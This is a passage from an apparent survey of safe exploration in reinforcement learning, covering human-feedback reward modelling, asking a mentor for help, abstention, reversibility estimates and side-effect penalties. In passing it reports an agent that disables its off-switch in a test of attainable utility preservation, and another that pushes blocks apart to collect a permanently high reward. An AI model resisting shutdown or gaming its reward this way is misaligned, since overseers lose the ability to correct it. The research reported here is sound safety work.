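Most random sequences would be uninformative, so the program creates four kinds that are likely to be more useful. The first kind is sequences that the networks rate differently from one another, and the second is sequences unlike anything the person has seen. The third is sequences that the networks rate very highly, because some of those ratings may be mistakes that an agent would exploit. The fourth is sequences that the networks rate very badly, which provide examples of danger that ordinary behavior would rarely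 produce.

To create a sequence τ, the program maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the sequence should be and p measures how likely it is under the generative model. In this formula, λ sets how much realism matters. If it is too low, the person may see impossible or incomprehensible events. If it is too high, she may see only ordinary ones.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner farthest from the trap but later had to start close to it. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on behavior from the training environment learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

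The test strongly favored ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues designed it so that an agent in training would rarely reach the trap, while ReQueST could request feedback on any location, whether or not the agent could reach it. A program that had the right answers took the place of the person. The result shows that the method can work when someone knows every danger and labels it correctly.

### ReQueST with real people

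In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with paid contractors in a simulated 3D world. The agent saw through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, trying to avoid the edge. They produced about 15,000 recordings, from which a neural network learned to predict the next images. One contractor then spent eight hours judging short videos made by this network, and another two-hour session covered videos chosen to expose mistakes. They judged the videos by drawing a curve instead of labelling each step. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

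A standard model-free agent learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. The penalty for a fall was only as large as the reward for one apple. When the penalty was five or ten times as large, the agent failed to learn the task.

The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. Across arenas of different sizes, its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the model-free agent's. All these falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring, and the researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent them. After training, the agent itself rarely fell. An agent that acted at random collected one apple and fell in about half of its episodes, so the task was not trivially safe.

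In a second test, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the intended task, because its rewards came from the contractors' judgments, not the blocks. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

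The type of judgment mattered too. When people could only label moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to collect one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 videos showed the agent eating an apple, so the labels contained little information about the task. With curves instead of labels, performance stopped improving after about 250 judgments, so most of the work went into recording safe behavior rather than judging imagined behavior.

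### Where the knowledge of danger comes from

ReQueST lets an agent learn about unsafe states without visiting them, but its generative model must first be trained on data from the environment. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random exploration, which they acknowledge may include visits to unsafe states. They argue that the harm would happen once and the model could then be used for many later tasks. They also suggest training on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

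Rahtz and colleagues tested whether safe data is enough. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new model on the rest, and collected new judgments of its videos. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe. The contractors knew that falling was bad, could see the edge in the videos, and gave low scores to anything close to it, so the model didn't need examples of falls.

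This works best when the danger can be seen approaching. It is harder when a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the robot could practise with plastic cups, in the hope that the model learns enough about dropping to predict what would happen to porcelain. For tasks such as helicopter aerobatics, only a few experts can provide safe recordings, and general exploration wouldn't cover the unusual movements.

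The people who judge the videos must also be able to recognize the danger. The researchers think this is reasonable for current tasks, but warn that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognize.

The delivery robot could have the same problem with its metal plate. If its model has learned only from trips across solid floor, the generated video will probably show the robot rolling safely over the plate. An engineer who doesn't know about the shaft may give the trip a high score because it looks safe and quick. The robot will then take that route on the real platform. An engineer who has looked under the plate would mark the same video as unsafe.

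## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A person who blocks dangerous actions has to watch the whole time, and a person who judges videos in advance can judge only what the videos show. The agent could instead decide when to ask for help. The delivery robot would drive alone on familiar floor and ask an engineer what to do when it came to something new, such as the metal plate. This saves labour and prevents harm only if the robot asks rarely but still asks about dangers in time to avoid them.

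### Why average safety is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give this idea a mathematical form. At each step the agent observes its situation x, then either picks an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, provided none has happened so far. Over T steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of its payoffs:

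μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and requires only that the average loss per step shrinks. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an almost perfect average, but only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps. If it were ten times safer at each step but ran for ten times as long, its chance of surviving the whole run would still be 37%. Longer runs become safer overall only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps grows.

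The agent never observes its payoffs. A robot that crosses a strip of floor without falling can't tell whether its chance of falling was zero or 10%. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as runs get longer.

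### Applying old answers to new situations

To act without asking, the agent must use an answer it received in one situation to choose an action in another. The assumption that lets it do so is local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference it makes in situation x to take the action the mentor would have chosen in x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant L. Suppose L is 0.1 per metre and the engineer told the robot to keep going at a spot half a metre away. If the robot keeps going here too, its chance of catastrophe is at most 5 percentage points higher than if it did what she would do here.

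Distance can measure differences other than physical separation. In their 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs to measure how far its situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or construct the description itself.

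### Why rare questions can fail

Local generalization does not, in general, make it safe to ask rarely. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of situations in which an agent asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and every situation it will face.

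The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections with no pattern among them. Suppose the robot keeps arriving at random points along a wall one unit long, divided into 10,000 strips. In each strip, turning one way carries no risk, while turning the other way carries a risk that rises from zero at the strip's borders to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. This satisfies local generalization with L = 1, but knowing the safe direction in one strip doesn't help the robot predict it in the next.

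If the robot asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it asks nothing about at least 9,000 strips. It can only guess there, so it turns the wrong way about 450,000 times, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about 0.001%. With far fewer strips, the robot could ask about every one, and with as many strips as steps, each wrong turn would carry so little risk that the robot would often survive.

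### Limits on the mentor's policy

The engineer's policy in this example is a list of 10,000 unrelated rules. An agent can do much better if it knows that her policy belongs to a simpler set. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains every possible combination of answers. It is 10,000 for the strips, but only 1 for policies of the form "brake if the edge is closer than some distance", because no such policy brakes at one distance and keeps going at a shorter one.

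The theorem can rely on a low VC dimension if situations arrive with some randomness. An opponent who chose the situations could always present a distance halfway between the longest at which the engineer is known to brake and the shortest at which she is known to keep going, and the agent could guess wrong every time. To exclude this, the theorem assumes a limit on how often situations fall within any small region. If an opponent does choose the situations, the theorem instead assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes the opponent can force. Plaut and colleagues show that an agent can also succeed with some sets that don't meet this condition, but they leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough.

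### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The agent starts with a list of candidate policies that includes the mentor's or a close approximation to it. At each step, it does the following:

1. It gives each candidate a weight according to how well the candidate has matched the mentor's past answers, and uses these weights to propose an action.
2. It looks through stored situations in which the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
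3. If that distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor, does what she would do, and stores the situation with her answer.
4. If the distance is below the threshold, it takes the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps, it asks anyway and lowers the weight of candidates that got the answer wrong.

Step 2 compares the current situation only with past ones in which the engineer chose the action the robot now proposes. If the robot proposes to keep going, but the engineer has always told it to brake in similar situations, those answers don't make the current situation familiar. The robot has to find a similar situation in which she chose to keep going, or ask her.

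The agent can still make mistakes, but local generalization limits the harm. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance ε of the present one, so each mistake adds at most L × ε to the risk. The total added risk is at most L × ε times the number of mistakes.

Suppose the robot will run for a million steps and two numbers describe its situation. The 2025 version of the algorithm sets ε to 0.01 and makes about 100,000 random checks. If the engineer's policy comes from a set with a Littlestone dimension of 5, the robot makes at most 50 mistakes on average. With L = 0.1, these mistakes add at most 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The engineer has to answer the random checks, which take up about a tenth of all steps, and also the questions about unfamiliar situations.

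### Environments with irreversible errors

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards in an environment where one action can permanently change which states it can reach. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows her own path. In the Heaven or Hell problem, if the mentor would have reached Heaven, an agent in Hell is compared with her performance there, even if it does as well as anyone could in Hell.

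The algorithm stays the same. Because the agent never observes payoffs, its behavior satisfies the catastrophe guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chance of moving to a worse state than the mentor would have reached. Regret then has two parts, one for ending up in worse states than the mentor and one for choosing worse actions there. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model.

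If n numbers describe the state, both the total regret and the number of questions grow at most roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T gives an average regret per step of about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible average is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound gives these values:

| Numbers describing the state | Average regret over a million steps | Steps needed for an average of 0.1 |
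|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 4 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The share of steps on which the agent asks follows the same pattern, so with ten numbers it could still be asking about half the time after a million steps. At ten steps a second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. Even an average regret of 0.1 may not be safe, because if the mentor earns 1 at every step, a robot with a 10% chance of destroying itself at the start also has an average regret of 0.1.

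A robot's position on a floor can be described in two dimensions. Adding its velocity, the direction it faces, the weight of its parcel and how wet the floor is brings the total to seven, and a small camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096. For realistic descriptions like these, the theorem shows that the agent will eventually learn but gives almost no information about how well it will perform in any practical length of time. Performance could be much better than the theorem's worst case, for instance if the robot sees only a few kinds of image. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would reduce the number of questions, since the mentor's answers would no longer have to cover the whole space.

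The scaling is also poor without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the agent can recover from every error. The agent needs many examples because it has to find similar ones in a high-dimensional space.

### Asking when there is something to learn

Bayesian agents decide when to ask a mentor by considering which worlds are still plausible, so they don't need a measure of distance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed one called Mentee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Mentee keeps one set of probabilities over possible environments and another over possible mentor policies.

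Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor took over for the next m steps. If this expected information gain is G, and η is a constant that the designer chooses, it calculates

min(1, ηG/m)

The agent calculates its probability of deferring to the mentor by averaging these values over different lengths m, giving most weight to short ones, and also taking recent estimates into account. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step contributes 0.2, and a gain of 10 bits or more contributes the maximum of 1.

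Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of deferring to the mentor therefore approaches zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, in any computable environment, Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor if its prior includes the mentor's policy and its discounting keeps its planning horizon bounded.

Mentee outperformed the three asymptotically optimal agents on the 100-cell grid of traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it on about 6.7% of steps. Mentee also earned more reward than the mentor, because it remembered where the rewards were and went back to them.

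Mentee also had prior knowledge that made caution easier. It knew that each cell was empty, a wall, a source of reward or a trap, and at first gave each possibility a 25% chance. Stepping into an untried cell was therefore an obvious gamble. The other agents had the same information, so the comparison shows the value of leaving exploration to a mentor. But it doesn't show how Mentee would handle a danger it had no reason to suspect.

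Cohen, Catt and Hutter claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. When it isn't deferring to the mentor, Mentee does what it believes will earn the most reward, and it can be wrong. Its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it learns nothing about what is under the metal plate from seeing her avoid it. If Mentee gives the shaft world a probability of 0.5%, and the conveyor and the fall have the same values as before, it will drive onto the plate once it has nothing more to learn from watching her.

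### Treating the advisor's choices as evidence

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the advisor's choices informative by assuming two things about her. She never takes an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and in every state she takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. The algorithm works as follows:

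1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and for a set number of steps follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If the advisor would sometimes take this action under every one of them, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise it delegates, which means that the advisor acts while the agent observes her action and the result.
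4. It updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become too low.

Suppose the delivery robot considers the conveyor and shaft worlds equally likely, and the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time. She would sometimes drive onto the plate in the conveyor world, but never in the shaft world. As long as both worlds remain plausible, the robot delegates to her whenever it wants to try the plate, so it learns which world it is in without risking a fall. If she drives onto the plate even once, the robot can rule out the shaft. If she stays off it 50 times in a row, the conveyor world's probability falls to at most about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), and the robot soon gives up on the plate.

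The robot can also become much better than its advisor, because the advisor needs to take the best action only occasionally. Kosoy proves that when the agent's planning horizon is 16 times as long, the bound on average regret halves, while the number of delegations only about doubles. But the proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the true world must be among the hypotheses. The bounds also grow faster than the number of hypotheses. If each of 100 floor cells could be safe or unsafe, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible floors, so the guarantee has no practical value.

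### When the mentor or the measure is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the mentor, and the 2024 and 2025 results only compare the agent with her. If the engineer's own choices carry a 1-in-10,000 risk at each step, she has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and a robot that does equally well has no regret. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues say high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

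A mentor can avoid a danger without understanding it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think blocking is the better method when a person can recognize risky actions as they arise, because it interferes less with a capable agent. In complex environments, though, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and not recognize the danger when someone else attempts it. Letting such a person do the exploring is then safer than having her watch the agent explore. This protection disappears if she has no habit to follow. An engineer who has never seen the metal plate and doesn't know about the shaft may tell the robot to drive on.

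The robot may also fail to ask. The 2025 algorithm assumes it can measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, a major unsolved problem. If the robot's description of the floor leaves out what is underneath, the plate looks almost identical to the solid metal plates it has already crossed with the engineer's approval. The measured distance is close to zero, so the robot doesn't ask. The robot can also waste time by asking when it doesn't need to. If it compares camera images pixel by pixel, a change in the lighting could make the whole platform look unfamiliar, while a thin film of water might hardly register.

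### Agents that learn when to ask

Researchers have also trained agents to decide when they need help, but without these mathematical guarantees. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of doing this in 19 simulated environments. Each agent had mastered its training tasks alone, then faced unfamiliar ones with an expert available. At every step, a learned policy chose whether the agent or the expert should act, and was penalized for choosing the expert.

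The agents had never encountered the expert during training, so Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation, using a poorly trained agent in place of the one needing help and the fully trained agent in place of the expert. This helped them predict which policies would work on the unfamiliar tasks. But no method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible, which the researchers attribute to the simple kind of policy these methods used. The score was reward minus a penalty for using help, so it doesn't show how many catastrophes an agent would have avoided.

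Two papers apply the idea to driving and to software agents. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car asks an expert for advice when its uncertainty is high compared with recent values, up to a fixed total number of requests. Both the relative threshold and the limit on requests could be risky where mistakes are fatal. After a long stretch of unfamiliar traffic, the same uncertainty might no longer trigger a request, and a car that has used up its requests must handle the next unfamiliar situation without help. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the mentor is another AI model, and a trained controller decides when an agent should consult it. A stronger model may be available at any hour, but it needs information about the danger to give useful advice.

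*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested learned help requests with 20 people. Each person supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking the objects it had detected. The robot had learned from simulated missions to predict whether it could make progress alone and whether help was likely to be useful. In ten-minute sessions, it sent an average of 10.7 alerts, compared with 17.0 under fixed rules about slow movement and lack of progress. On average, 63% of its alerts led to useful help, compared with 47% under the fixed rules. It also explored more ground, and people reported a lower workload than with no alerts or with the fixed rules.

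The danger in this experiment was mostly that the robot would get stuck, and the training rewarded requests for help that led to more exploration. If an engineer had responded to an alert by stopping the robot at a cliff, the robot would have explored no new ground, so the alert would have counted as a failure. To learn to ask for help in avoiding catastrophes, a robot would need to be trained with a different measure of useful help.

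Help also takes time to arrive. In a separate simulated test, Jiang and colleagues assumed that people respond to alerts immediately, but they note that real users may delay or ignore them. In the real sessions, the robot took an average of 11 seconds after an alert to start exploring effectively again, not significantly less than the 14 seconds under the fixed rules. At 2 metres per second, the delivery robot would travel 22 metres in that time, so it would have to stop before asking. It could easily do so in the middle of a platform, but an aeroplane in flight can't stop to wait for an answer.

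## Holding back when the outcome is unknown

If an agent stops to ask for help and nobody answers, it has to decide for itself whether to go on. It can follow a conservative default even before anyone has identified a particular harm. The simplest default is to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. Others let the agent act as long as it can undo the result or keep most of its options open.

### Committing or abstaining

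Liaw and Plaut designed their model for agents that have no mentor, or whose mentor may arrive too late. In each round, the agent meets a situation x, described by n numbers, and either commits to a task policy it already has or abstains. The origin is the most familiar situation, where committing gives a positive reward, and the distance ‖x‖ from the origin measures how unfamiliar x is. For the delivery robot, committing could mean driving on as usual, abstaining could mean standing still, and ‖x‖ could measure how different the floor is from floors it knows.

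The reward for committing is at most 1, while the possible loss is unlimited, unlike in methods that use the safety margin of a safe starting policy. However, the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance.

Suppose that L is 1 and committing gives a reward of 1 − ‖x‖. Half of all situations are at distance ‖x‖ = 2, a quarter at 4, an eighth at 8, and so on. A robot that commits in the first round, whatever it sees, loses 1, 3, 7 or 15 points with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. These cases add 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94 to its expected loss, and each greater distance adds nearly 1 more, so the expected loss is infinite. Liaw and Plaut prove that whenever the average distance is infinite, some reward function gives infinite expected regret to every algorithm that always commits in the first round. Their proof also covers agents that commit with a fixed probability or wait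 a fixed number of rounds first. Standard bandit algorithms start by trying every action at least once, so the theorem applies to them.

Caution has limits too. Suppose the robot will run for 100 rounds and every situation it meets is at distance 100. In one world its policy works everywhere, so committing always yields 1. In the other, committing yields 1 − 100 = −99. The robot can't tell the worlds apart until it commits.

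| Choice | Loss if the policy works | Loss if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at least once | 0 or more | 99 or more | At least 49.5 |
| Never commit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Either way, the robot loses on average about half of what it could have earned, and longer runs don't help if the situations get more distant in proportion to the run's length. So no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero. The two choices look equally bad here only because L is 1. With L = 10, committing loses at least 499.5 on average, while never committing still loses 50.

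Waiting doesn't help, because the robot learns nothing about committing while it abstains.

### A trusted region

If some situations are familiar enough, the agent can learn from those. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and divides it into small sections. In each round, it does the following:

1. If the situation is outside the trusted region, it abstains.
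2. If the situation is inside, it takes the average reward from past commitments in that section, then adds an allowance for noise and another for differences within the section. If the total is below zero, it abstains there from then on.
3. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

Suppose the average in one section is −2, and the two allowances are 1.5 and 0.1. The total is −0.4, so the robot stops committing there. In a section it has never tried, the allowance for noise is infinite, so the robot commits. Inside the trusted region, the algorithm therefore accepts unknown outcomes that could be bad, and avoids only those that could be bad enough to spoil the whole run.

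The radius is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. With L = 1, the robot can lose at most about 14 points from a single mistake in the million-round run, out of a million it might earn. If the metal plate is at distance 20, the robot will stay off it in any run shorter than about 485 million rounds. In a longer run, it would try the plate without having learned anything new about it, because a longer run can make up for a larger loss.

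This makes the method unsuitable for a robot that a single fall would destroy. The radius doesn't shrink when L is larger. With L = 2,000, a commitment inside the same region could lose more than 27,000 points, and the algorithm would still make it. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed T, since a long enough run can make up for any of them. They suggest studying traps that an agent can never leave.

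They prove that, when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The first part covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers opportunities the agent misses outside it. Average regret per round shrinks to zero, but slowly. With one number describing the situation and all constants set to 1, the first part still comes to 1.9 per round after a million rounds. An agent that never does anything loses at most 1 per round, so the bound offers no improvement on that until about 25 million rounds.

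### What caution gained in simulations

The algorithm did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran it for up to 500,000 rounds, ten times in each setting, with a single number x describing each situation. In some settings the task policy always gave a reward of 1. In others it gave 1 − |x|, so the agent should have committed only when x was near 0. The settings also differed in whether very unfamiliar situations were extremely rare or fairly common.

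| Policy works | Very unfamiliar situations | Always commit | Always abstain | Standard learner | Cautious learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | Rare | Best | Worst | Good | Good |
| Everywhere | Common | Best | Worst | Good | Good |
| Near the origin | Rare | Very poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Near the origin | Common | Very poor | Poor | Very poor | Good |

Caution made a decisive difference only in the last setting. About half of the longest runs there would include a situation more than 459,000 units from the origin. An agent that committed in that situation would lose nearly as much as the most any agent could gain in 500,000 rounds. A learner can do without caution where such situations almost never arise, but a designer has to know they are that rare before choosing the standard learner.

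These tests matched the theory's assumptions, but a real robot might not. The algorithm must be given L, the noise level and the length of the run. It also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect what it meets next, but a robot changes its next situation by driving forward. Unlike SafeOpt, it never uses good results in one section to enlarge the trusted region, so useful evidence goes unused.

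### Keeping a way back

An agent has to enter some unfamiliar places to learn about them. SafeMDP lets the agent enter only places that it has certified as safe and that the agent can get back from. Another method is to check only that the agent can get back. This doesn't require a list of harms, because many serious harms, such as a fall or a dead battery, also stop the agent from getting back.

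Moldovan and Abbeel's cautious explorer follows this rule on a grid of squares with different heights. It can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. It may move to a square only if the part of the map it has already seen contains a guaranteed route back. Suppose it stands at height 3 and sees a square at height 1. It couldn't climb straight back up, so it doesn't step down. If it later sees a square at height 2 that connects the two, it may step down. The agent only has to be able to reverse a move eventually, and a forbidden move can become permitted as it sees more of the map.

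The agent can plan this way because it knows the rules for climbing and is uncertain only about the heights. When it is uncertain where its actions lead, finding the best policy that keeps a way back is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a conservative approximation, which they expect to work on grids of 10,000 squares or more.

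### Learning what can't be undone

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) try to learn from experience which actions an agent can reverse. They call an action reversible if some policy returns the agent to its original state with probability 1, and irreversible if no policy has any chance of doing so.

Their method uses the order of events. In recordings of a busy loading platform, a door is sometimes open before it is closed and sometimes closed before it is open, but a parcel is always intact before it is crushed. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably hard to reverse.

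Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the probability of seeing the original state second is at least half the agent's chance of returning to it. If that probability is 5%, the agent's chance of returning is at most 10%. But this applies to the agent's behavior in the recordings, so if the agent never tries to pick up a fallen box, the fall will look permanent. They rely on the agent's behavior being varied enough to avoid this, which is a strong requirement when reversal takes many steps. In one example from the puzzle game Sokoban, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. If an agent chose among four moves with equal probability, the theory would guarantee only that the probability of seeing the original state second is at least about 3 in 100 billion, which is hard to tell from zero. In practice, the network's estimates for Sokoban were highly accurate.

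An agent can use estimates of reversibility in two ways. A penalty discourages actions that seem irreversible, but the agent can still take them when the reward is high enough. A filter rejects those actions and makes the agent choose again. The penalty helped an agent solve all 1,000 levels in a Sokoban test, where one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the filter on a task in which an agent could take a stone path to its goal or ruin the grass by crossing it. With the filter, the agent learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training. In another test, random actions combined with the filter kept a pole balanced on a cart for up to 50,000 steps, the longest run allowed. Two standard learning algorithms kept it balanced for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

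In both tests, the network had first trained on recordings of an agent acting at random. In the balancing test, those runs lasted 20 steps on average before they failed, and the random agent on the lawn presumably ruined a lot of grass. The filter let a later agent avoid the harm because an earlier agent had already caused it. If no robot has ever driven onto the metal plate, the network can only extrapolate from things that resemble the plate.

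The designer must also choose how strict the filter should be. A lenient filter lets some irreversible actions through, while a strict one can prevent the agent from doing its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes using a single threshold for every situation and a fixed time window that misses longer routes back. It replaces the network with a running estimate of whether the agent can return within a chosen number of steps, and adds an operation that rolls back mistakes. That operation can work in a simulation, but it can't reverse a fall from a real platform. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, with reversibility as one dimension of the test.

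### Charging for lost options

A strict ban on irreversible actions also bans useful ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that can't make an omelette because it may not break eggs. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead, so that the agent can still do something irreversible if the task is worth it. Their penalty measures how many states the agent can no longer reach:

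penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here c is the current state, and b is a baseline state that the agent would otherwise be in. The sum covers all N states s. In the simplest version, R(b, s) is 1 if the agent can get from b to s and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the delivery robot has to push a crate out of its way. If it does nothing, it can still reach all 100 states of its small world. Taking the short route jams the crate in a corner for good and makes 60 of those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.6. Taking a longer route pushes the crate aside and makes only 10 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.1. The short route saves time worth 2 points. If the designer multiplies the penalties by 10, the short route's penalty is 5 points larger than the longer route's, so the robot takes the longer route. If the designer multiplies them by 3, the difference is only 1.5 points, so the robot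 takes the short route and jams the crate.

A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline state exactly would treat both routes as equally bad. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent with that penalty pushed a box into a corner, while an agent with the graded penalty took the longer route.

The choice of baseline matters as well:

| Baseline | Behavior it can encourage | Example |
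|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | Preventing changes that other people want | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good work | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects the reward and puts it back to break |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Overlooking delayed harm | The agent puts a vase on a moving belt, where it breaks later |

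Krakovna and colleagues correct the last problem by predicting what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing more. With that correction, an agent given the graded penalty avoided all the unwanted behavior in their three main tests.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation, a method that gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalizes any action that changes how much reward it could get from them, compared with doing nothing. The idea is that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many possible goals, probably including the one the designers should have specified. On small grids, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had described to the agent.

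Delayed effects were a problem here too. In one test, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps. With the discount factor used, staying on forever was worth 250. If the agent waited one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so waiting was worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately was therefore only 1 instead of 250, so the agent disabled it.

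Neither method makes exploration safe by itself. Turner and colleagues say they are concerned with the behavior that training produces, not with mistakes made during training. Their agent explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues' agent used the moves it had already made to work out which states it could reach, so it could recognize the loss of an option only if it had already discovered that option. They also tuned the weight of the penalty separately for each test, using a score that reflected what the designers really wanted. The results show that a suitable weight exists for these tasks, but not that a designer could find it before any harm occurs.

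### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these comparisons become unreliable when inaction causes harm. If a car on a motorway switches off its engine and brakes to a halt, it may cause a crash. Suppose another car is following 30 metres behind, with both travelling at 30 metres per second. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car travels 45 metres before braking, and the two collide if they brake equally hard. Liaw and Plaut's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that abstaining always yields zero.

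A dangerous baseline also distorts the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car leaves the agent with at least as many options as a crash would, so it receives no penalty for the spill. Attainable utility preservation has a further problem because it penalizes gains as well as losses. When missing a single turn would cause a crash, making the turn greatly changes the reward the agent could get later, so the agent receives a huge penalty for staying on the road.

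One reply is to design a fallback for each situation. A car, for example, could follow the road, slow down gradually and stop on the hard shoulder. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a baseline, but note that such a rule is hard to define for all tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lets the designer assign a different baseline action to each state. The baseline could be the action with the lowest known harm, the action on which several evaluators' scores vary least, or doing nothing. The agent chooses the baseline more often as it becomes more cautious, so if the baseline is bad, more caution would make the agent more dangerous.

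Another option is to keep the agent in situations where doing nothing is safe. Moldovan and Abbeel suggest that experienced pilots could specify the speeds, positions and angles from which a robot helicopter would land safely if its controls shut down. This gives the agent a reliable default but rules out some useful tasks, such as joining a motorway, because a moving car there isn't safe without control.

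Both replies require knowledge that a simple rule of inaction seemed to make unnecessary. Someone has to know that the hard shoulder is safe, or which angles a helicopter can land from.

### Harm that blocks no path

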